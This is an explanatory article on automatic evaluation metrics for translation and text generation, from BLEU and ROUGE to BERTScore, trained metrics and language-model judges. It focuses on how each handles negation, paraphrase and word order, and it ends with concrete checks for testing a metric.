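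Replacing ROUGE doesn't settle whether a model has lost the knowledge. Singh and colleagues found that unlearned models often gave the supposedly forgotten answer when someone reworded the question. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely. It criticizes MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, for treating low ROUGE-L as evidence of removal without comparing the model with one that never saw the text. ROUGE-L can be low because the model has forgotten the text, refuses to answer or has merely learned to phrase things differently.

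### How widely are the scores still used?

Evaluation habits have changed slowly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers and found that 74.3% used BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation. Cavalin and colleagues found that 341 of 345 translation papers published at two leading conferences from 2020 to 2023 reported BLEU. Only ten stated how they had combined the sentences into one score. Yang and colleagues found that the share reporting BLEU was about 11 percentage points lower for 2020 to 2025, so its use may be declining, although the two groups chose their papers differently.

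Image captioning shows a clearer shift away from word-matching metrics. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) found 71 automatic metrics in 314 papers from 15 conferences and journals. Most papers still relied on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. The first four compare words, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the captions mention. The share of word-matching metrics has declined in recent years as authors add others.

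Human evaluation has also become less common, which removes the check that would reveal a misleading score. Every captioning paper from 2010 to 2014 had people judge the captions, but only 94 of the 314 papers from the whole period did. Of those, 19 reported whether the differences were statistically significant and 6 reported whether the judges agreed with one another.

Berger and colleagues also tested 20 of the metrics on collections of human ratings. The five popular metrics agreed with the ratings less than almost all the newer ones did. On one collection of machine-written and human-written captions, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.10 and ROUGE's was 0.19, while the best newer metric reached 0.45.

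The high count of papers overstates the harm in one respect. Many papers report BLEU or ROUGE beside better metrics so that readers can compare results with older work, and scores that nobody relies on don't distort those comparisons. The scores do harm when people use them to decide which system to release, which paper to accept or which line of research to continue. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that researchers had dropped promising ideas because BLEU did not improve. They named attempts to improve how translation systems handle syntax and words with several meanings, and suggested testing these again with human judges.

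### Where the scores remain defensible

**Successive versions of one system.** Two versions of a system usually share vocabulary and style, so wording mismatches affect both scores about equally, and the IBM group's argument holds. Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems of similar design. Reiter accepted it for quick checks while developing translation systems, but not as the main evidence in a paper.

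Microsoft's data seem to support this strongly. Among 161 pairs of an old and a new internal model that people rated significantly differently, BLEU gave the better model the higher score in 99.4%. Among 246 pairs of a Microsoft model and a competitor's, it did so in 90.7%. But the company had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human judges, so models that people would have liked but that scored poorly on BLEU are missing from the data. The 99.4% shows that a rise in BLEU within one line of models usually went with a real improvement, but it doesn't measure how many improvements BLEU missed. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that relying on BLEU probably led them to reject better models.

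BLEU also has to be sensitive to the change. Repairing all 20 reversed sentences in the example above would raise the score by at most 0.28 points. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore advised against using BLEU to measure improvements that occur rarely in a test set, and better handling of negation is usually such an improvement.

BLEU and ROUGE can detect missing text. Suppose the system in the example makes no other errors but returns nothing for 20 of the 1,000 sentences. Its outputs total 19,600 tokens against 20,000 in the references, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 20,000/19,600) = 0.980 and BLEU falls by 2.0 points, seven times as much as it fell for the 20 false statements. This loss can disappear if the other outputs are longer than their references. ROUGE scores each text separately, so every empty output counts as 0 in the average. Either score can also flag truncated output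 or answers in the wrong language, and both take very little compute.

**Languages without learned metrics.** Learned metrics need training text. Cavalin and colleagues estimate that they cover about a hundred languages, while almost 7,000 lack enough data even to train a translation system. For the languages they don't cover, Kocmi and colleagues recommend chrF over BLEU. chrF is also a string-based score, but it computes an F-score from runs of characters instead of words, and it was slightly more accurate than BLEU in their tests.

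Comparing characters instead of words can help with Romanized Nepali, which is Nepali written in the Latin alphabet. It has no standard spelling, so one writer's "khana" is another's "khaana". The two words don't match in BLEU or ROUGE, but they share the three-letter runs "kha" and "ana", which gives an F1 of 4/7. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (Rimal and Rimal, 2026) compared three language models before and after training on 9,000 examples. Because spelling varies, it used a relative of chrF together with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and a measure of how well each model predicted the test text. Before training, none of the three could write Romanized Nepali at all. A crude score is good enough to show whether a model has learned to write the language.

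However, matching characters makes the failure on negation worse. "Unsafe" contains both of the three-letter runs in "safe", while "sound" contains neither. A developer who relies on chrF alone would therefore see a report score higher for calling a safe bridge unsafe than for calling it sound.

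## Do metrics that compare meaning avoid these failures?

Like BLEU, chrF compares spellings, so it gives no credit for "sound" in place of "safe". Newer scores use a trained language model instead. BERTScore compares the vectors that the model computes for each word, BLEURT and COMET learn from human ratings, and a model judge is a large language model prompted to give a grade. These newer scores are meant to recognise paraphrases, and they do this far better than BLEU and ROUGE. They vary widely in how much they deduct for a reversed meaning.

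### BERTScore: partial credit for similar words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR prefer the candidate "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", because only the first repeats "people like". BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity, in four steps:

1. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa turns every token of the candidate and the reference into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the whole sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan".
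2. A program computes the cosine similarity between each candidate token and each reference token. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Each reference token takes the similarity of its closest candidate token, and the average of these values is the recall. Each candidate token takes the similarity of its closest reference token, and that average is the precision.
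4. The score is F1, as in ROUGE.

BERTScore can give "lorries" most of the credit for matching "trucks" without a dictionary. If the tokens of the bridge paraphrase were matched with an average similarity of 0.85, its BERTScore would be 0.85, compared with a ROUGE-1 of 0.333.

The same averaging reduces the penalty for a negation. When the candidate says that the bridge "is not safe", every reference token still has a copy in the candidate, so "not" isn't counted in the recall and is only one of 21 terms in the precision. If the other words kept the same vectors, BERTScore could not fall below 40/41 = 0.976, which is the ROUGE-1 score. Any larger drop has to come from "not" changing the vectors of the words around it.

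Adding "not" changes the vectors of the words around it, but usually not by much. Language models learn their vectors by predicting words from context, and "safe" and "unsafe" fit the same contexts ("the water is … to drink"), so their vectors are similar. Suppose a candidate adds "not" to a 20-token reference. If "safe" has a similarity of 0.90 with itself across the two sentences, the other 19 shared tokens have 0.97, and "not" is closest to "is" at 0.60, then recall is 0.967, precision is 0.949 and BERTScore is 0.958. For the score to fall to the paraphrase's 0.85, the 20 shared tokens would need an average similarity of about 0.86, so "not" would have to change vectors substantially throughout the sentence.

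Two optional settings don't solve this. One weights words by rarity, as CIDEr does, which gives "not" a low weight. The other spreads out the scores, which in practice fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues averaged BERTScore over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then rescaled each score to (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). With a baseline of 0.80, the two scores above become 0.79 and 0.25. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order.

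BERTScore was clearly better than BLEU on ordinary translations. On single sentences from the 2018 WMT competition, its agreement with human ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.550 for German into English, compared with 0.415 for BLEU, and 0.264 for Chinese into English, compared with 0.178 for BLEU. On captions, the choice of BERTScore variant mattered more than the switch from BLEU to BERTScore. Across 12 captioning systems, BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.322 for its F1, −0.105 for its precision and −0.019 for BLEU.

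### The same words in a different order

Contextual vectors should also reflect who did what to whom, since a word's vector depends on its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that other researchers had made by swapping words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but describe trips in opposite directions. They used 667 items derived from questions on the website Quora and, for comparison, 5,000 ordinary pairs of Quora questions.

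Each figure below is the probability that a score rates a true paraphrase pair above a pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Score | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| chrF++ (characters and word pairs) | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore | 0.761 | 0.685 |
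| BERTScore, rare words weighted | 0.777 | 0.693 |

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L are almost useless on PAWS. BERTScore does better, but its lead over guessing shrinks by more than a quarter, from 0.261 to 0.185. Zhang and colleagues call this drop slight, which understates it. BERTScore still gets nearly a third of the comparisons the wrong way round.

The paper also lists a BERT classifier that other researchers had trained to recognise paraphrases using ordinary question pairs. It scored 0.963 on such pairs and 0.351 on PAWS, which is worse than guessing. It had evidently learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. When its training included PAWS examples, it scored 0.831. A language model can therefore learn to use word order for this task, but training on ordinary pairs did little to teach this.

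### BLEURT and COMET: learning from human ratings

BLEURT and COMET are trained on human ratings, unlike BERTScore, which has a fixed formula. According to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023), BLEURT uses a BERT model to encode the reference and the candidate, and one further layer to turn the result into a single quality score. BLEURT was trained first on altered Wikipedia sentences, then on translations that people had rated for WMT. Both steps adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between its score and the target.

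COMET compares the source text, the translation and the reference. The 2022 version, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used as a baseline in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, turns each text into one vector for the whole sentence and computes a score from the three vectors. Its developers trained it on human ratings from the WMT rounds of 2017 to 2019 and one further collection.

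Training a metric on human ratings should make it sensitive to the differences people care about, including a lost "not", but only if the rated translations contain such errors. Suppose one training example in 500 reverses the meaning of its source, people score it 0.2, and the metric gives it 0.8. The squared error is 0.36, which adds 0.0007 to the average. If the metric is typically off by 0.1 on the other examples, they contribute 0.01. Ignoring negation then accounts for only 7% of the total error, so training can reduce the error much more by improving the scores of the other examples.

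The underlying language models of that period were also poor at negation. Anschütz and colleagues cite experiments in which BERT completed sentences such as "a robin is a …" and "a robin is not a …" with the same kind of word.

### Nearly always lower, but not by much

Karpinska and colleagues tested seven learned metrics and the overlap scores on DEMETR, the set of translations with one planted error each. The results show that learned metrics improve on overlap scores but still have limits. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each metric scored the undamaged translation higher.

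| Metric | Critical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| chrF2, the best overlap score | 91.3 | 88.8 |
| COMET | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Prism | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| COMET-QE (no reference) | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Prism uses a translation model to estimate how well one sentence paraphrases another. A version without a reference reached 97.6% overall, and BARTScore, the seventh learned metric, reached 88.2%. COMET-QE did little better than BLEU. It scored the correct translation higher than a translation of a different sentence only about half the time, and in 88% of cases it scored a translation higher when the final full stop was removed. The learned metrics in this test date from 2019 to 2021, and COMET-QE's odd results are weak evidence about later reference-free metrics.

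DEMETR's sensitivity scale counts the drop to an empty output as 1. On that scale, the highest value any metric had for negation was BERTScore's 0.21, and BLEURT-20 had 0.15. Adding "not" to a copy of the bridge sentence lowers BLEU from 1 to 0.866, and an empty output scores 0, so BLEU's sensitivity in this example is 0.134. This is a single invented sentence, but it is similar in length to DEMETR's sentences, and it suggests that the learned metrics, despite their near-perfect ordering, were hardly more sensitive to "not" than BLEU.

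Smaller errors often lower the score more than a negation does. BERTScore had a sensitivity of 0.33 to putting the whole sentence in lower case, well above its sensitivity to a negation, and only 0.044 to a wrong number. BLEURT-20 had a sensitivity of 0.17 to repeating the last word four times. For COMET-QE, the sensitivity was 0.16 to a negation and between 0.46 and 0.72 to repeated words. A developer who averages such scores over a test set could therefore rank a system that occasionally reverses the meaning of a sentence above one that repeats words.

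### Training on negated pairs

In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20 gave a score of 0.67 to a sentence that reworded its reference and contradicted it through negation. They tried to fix this by giving BLEURT examples of this kind, which it had lacked.

They collected sentences with contradicting counterparts from four sources. The largest was a set of nearly 15,000 claims and refutations from Wikipedia, and another was a set of online reviews that they negated with their own program. They also used a language model to paraphrase each reference. After adding every pair in reverse order, they had 68,780 pairs, half negated (labeled 0) and half equivalent (labeled 1). They mixed in 9,264 human-rated WMT translations, about 12% of the total, so that the metric would still detect other errors.

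They trained two models on this material. NegBLEURT started from a very small version of BLEURT. The other started from a sentence encoder called MPNet, which turns a sentence into one vector, so that the cosine between two vectors can serve as a score. These are their DEMETR sensitivities:

| Planted change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet before training | MPNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
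| antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| pronoun of the wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| all words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| two neighbouring words swapped | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

NegBLEURT lowers the score of a negated translation nearly as much as that of an empty one. Its gain on antonyms is encouraging because it means the training taught the model more than to look for "not". However, sensitivity to shuffled words fell from 0.46 to 0.05, so someone who replaced BLEURT-20 with NegBLEURT would catch reversed meanings but accept scrambled sentences.

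The training may not have caused that loss. BLEURT-20 is a full-sized model, while NegBLEURT started from a model that represents each word with 128 numbers instead of the usual 768. On the damaged news articles of Koch and colleagues, the untrained BLEURT that Anschütz and colleagues compared with NegBLEURT was just as insensitive to swapped words. MPNet is the fairer comparison because the table includes the same model before and after training. Its sensitivity to shuffling didn't change.

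The training data had few examples that could improve either model's handling of word order, though. Almost all the pairs were either contradictions or fluent paraphrases, and paraphrases often reorder words and still get a 1. The classifier that failed on PAWS until it was trained on PAWS examples had the same problem. The training that produced MPNet's gain also made it worse in other ways. Its sensitivity to replaced names fell by two thirds, and its average on 20 document-retrieval tests dropped from 43.1 to 36.1.

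The labels are also coarse, since every negated pair counts as 0 whether the "not" reverses the safety verdict or denies that the engineer spoke on Friday. That is reasonable for a warning about a bridge, but a reader grading a long translation would want to distinguish the two.

### Asking a language model for a grade

A language model used as a judge needs no training on ratings. The evaluator gives it an instruction and the texts, and it returns a grade. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026), two translators who entered that year's WMT evaluation, ask OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only for a quality score for each segment, without making it name errors or justify the score. They send up to 20 segments at a time to save money. Other evaluators ask for a list of errors first, or supply a reference and a scale that describes each level.

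A language-model judge should handle paraphrase, since current models can recognize "lorry" and "truck" as synonyms. The retests of hallucination detectors and of unlearning support this: model judges agreed with people about correct answers far more often than ROUGE did. A model judge should also handle negation, since it receives both sentences and can compare their claims. But a model that detects a contradiction must still convert it into a score, and it may also misinterpret what a "not" implies.

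Two studies document that second problem in a different task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) asked models questions in a plain and a negated form. When a model had answered the plain form correctly, its answer changed under negation in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that adding the negation shifts the odds between the two possible answers in a consistent direction, but often not enough to change the model's answer. Neither study had models compare two texts, as a judge does. That job is easier because the "not" is a visible difference between the candidate and the reference.

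In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of similarity. They changed one sentence in each of a set of Wikipedia documents by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name. The models then rated how similar each changed document was to the original, from 0 to 100. The prompt told them to judge the underlying ideas, not the wording, and described four bands of scores.

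When the document was a single sentence, its negation scored an average of 18 out of 100 with GPT-4o and Gemma 4, and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four models fell in between. All seven deducted more for negation than for a changed name, and least for a changed conjunction. This improves on BLEU, whose score would drop about as much for "reportedly" as for "not". The newest model wasn't the strictest, however. The score of 52 was partly because the prompt gave credit for a shared subject.

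Longer documents can still score high when one sentence is negated, as they do with BLEU. In tests on documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. BLEU would be about 0.99 for a document of roughly 300 words. Some of this is unavoidable when rating the similarity of whole documents, since most of the text is unchanged. Checking whether a medical report contains a false statement requires a different question from how similar it is to another document.

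The judges' scores also depended on things that have nothing to do with the size of the error:

- **Place in the document.** GPT-4o and Gemma deducted up to 5.3 and 6.0 points more for a change in the first half than for one in the second. For the other models the difference was about one point at most.
- **Surrounding text.** In 19 of 21 combinations of model and change, scores rose when the sentences around the altered one came from an unrelated article, by up to 9.7 points.
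- **Wording of the prompt.** Gemma's average for negated documents was 81 with the original prompt, 91 without the four bands, and 64 with a scale that reserves its top level for complete equivalence.

With a fourth prompt, Gemma broke each document into facts of the form (subject, relation, object), and a program counted how many facts the two lists shared. Gemma often extracted different facts from the same text on different passes, so pairs of identical documents averaged only 58. A pair with an altered document scored higher than an identical pair of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons.

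Aksoy and colleagues note that their program always negated by inserting "not", so the test can't distinguish a judge that detects the change in meaning from one that treats any added "not" as serious. The experiment also contained no paraphrases or reordered sentences. It shows that current judges detect a negation, but not that they would rank a faithful rewording above a negated sentence.

*JudgeSense* (2026) lists further known biases in judges that choose between two texts, namely a preference for the text that comes first and a sensitivity to length. Favoring length is partly a human habit, as the people whose votes the paper used preferred the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. The *JudgeSense* benchmark measures whether a verdict changes when someone rewords the instruction but not the text being judged.

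### The latest evaluations on real translations

Tests with planted errors don't show how well a metric ranks real systems, but the annual WMT evaluation does. Its 2025 round covered 16 language pairs, with texts chosen to be hard to translate and output from around 20 systems per pair. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters with human raters on two tasks.

Strong language models came top on the first task, deciding which of two systems is better overall, but not on the second, ordering the translations of a single segment. The top three groups on the second task consisted of YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which match word vectors, and chrF, which beat most model judges and trained metrics even though it matches only characters.

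Lavie and colleagues say that this needs further analysis. One likely reason is that YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF had a professional translation to compare with, while most of the language-model entries worked from the source text alone. The choice of material may also have helped chrF. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This would leave out many cases in which the translations differ too little for chrF to separate them well.

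The result doesn't show that overlap scores handle negation well, because it covers whole translations with whatever errors the systems made. It also doesn't show that trained metrics have stopped working. *VakyArth* (2026) compared three of them with human ratings of 416 items in four Indian languages. The 2022 version of COMET, which missed the leading groups at WMT, had a rank correlation of 0.86, ahead of two newer metrics. A metric can get a high correlation across all items by separating good translations from obviously bad ones, while the WMT task requires choosing between several translations of the same text, which may all be decent. *VakyArth* found the best agreement where the errors were large and obvious, and still recommends human judges for implied meanings.

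Special test sets at WMT 2025 exposed other weaknesses in automatic raters, which gave credit to fluent text unrelated to the source, systematically favoured one gender, and agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data. BLEU has the reverse of the first weakness, since it gives credit to scrambled text that has the right words but no grammar.

The 2026 round, which ended in Budapest on 29 October (WMT, 2026), added the task of separating error-free translations from those with any error, which matters for negation. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If small, downloadable models now work well as judges, cost is no longer much of a reason to stay with BLEU.

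### Checks to run before trusting a score

An evaluator can find out in an afternoon how a metric or judge behaves on the texts that matter. The method is to make several copies of each reference with known differences and score them all. For the bridge sentence, the set might look like this:

| Copy of the reference | Same meaning? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | yes | 1 | 1 |
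| "is not dangerous" | yes | 0.814 | 0.927 |
| full paraphrase ("the crossing fit for heavy lorries") | yes | 0 | 0.333 |
| "is not safe" | no | 0.866 | 0.976 |
| the paraphrase with "unfit" for "fit" | no | 0 | 0.333 |
| four blocks scrambled | no | 0.773 | 1 |

A usable score ranks every copy marked "yes" above every copy marked "no", which BLEU and ROUGE-1 fail to do in several places. The two rows with "not" matter most for a model judge, because they show whether it responds to meaning or just marks down any "not". The two paraphrase rows test whether the score still reflects a reversal in meaning when the wording is already different. BLEURT-20's 0.67 came from this kind of case.

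The figure to report is the share of references for which the reworded copy scores higher than the negated one. With 100 references and a share of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good metric from a poor one. The size of the gap is also worth recording, because ordinary variations in wording will obscure a gap of a hundredth. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates a similar procedure for model judges, generating edits that should change the verdict and paraphrases that should not. It also varies length and layout.

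Software can make the copies, but a person should check them. Anschütz and colleagues released a free negation program. Like the program that Koch and colleagues used, it negates the main verb, even when the important claim is elsewhere in the sentence. It also makes mistakes on sentences with "not yet". A language model can write the paraphrases, which also need checking.

The copies used to test a judge should be as long as the real texts, because a judge that gives 30 to a negated sentence may give 95 to the report that contains it. If it does, the remedy is to grade the report sentence by sentence or to ask whether any statement contradicts the reference.

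Evaluators should also test whether an LLM judge is consistent. The judge should give full marks to a reference scored against itself, and Gemma did so more than 99% of the time with the three prompts that asked for a score. Running the same prompt twice shows how much the results vary by chance, and only larger changes can be attributed to rewording the prompt. When the judge picks the better of two texts, evaluators should run every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict flips.

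All of this has to be repeated when the judge or its prompt changes. The average scores that GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a negated sentence were 34 points apart, even though both models come from the same company.
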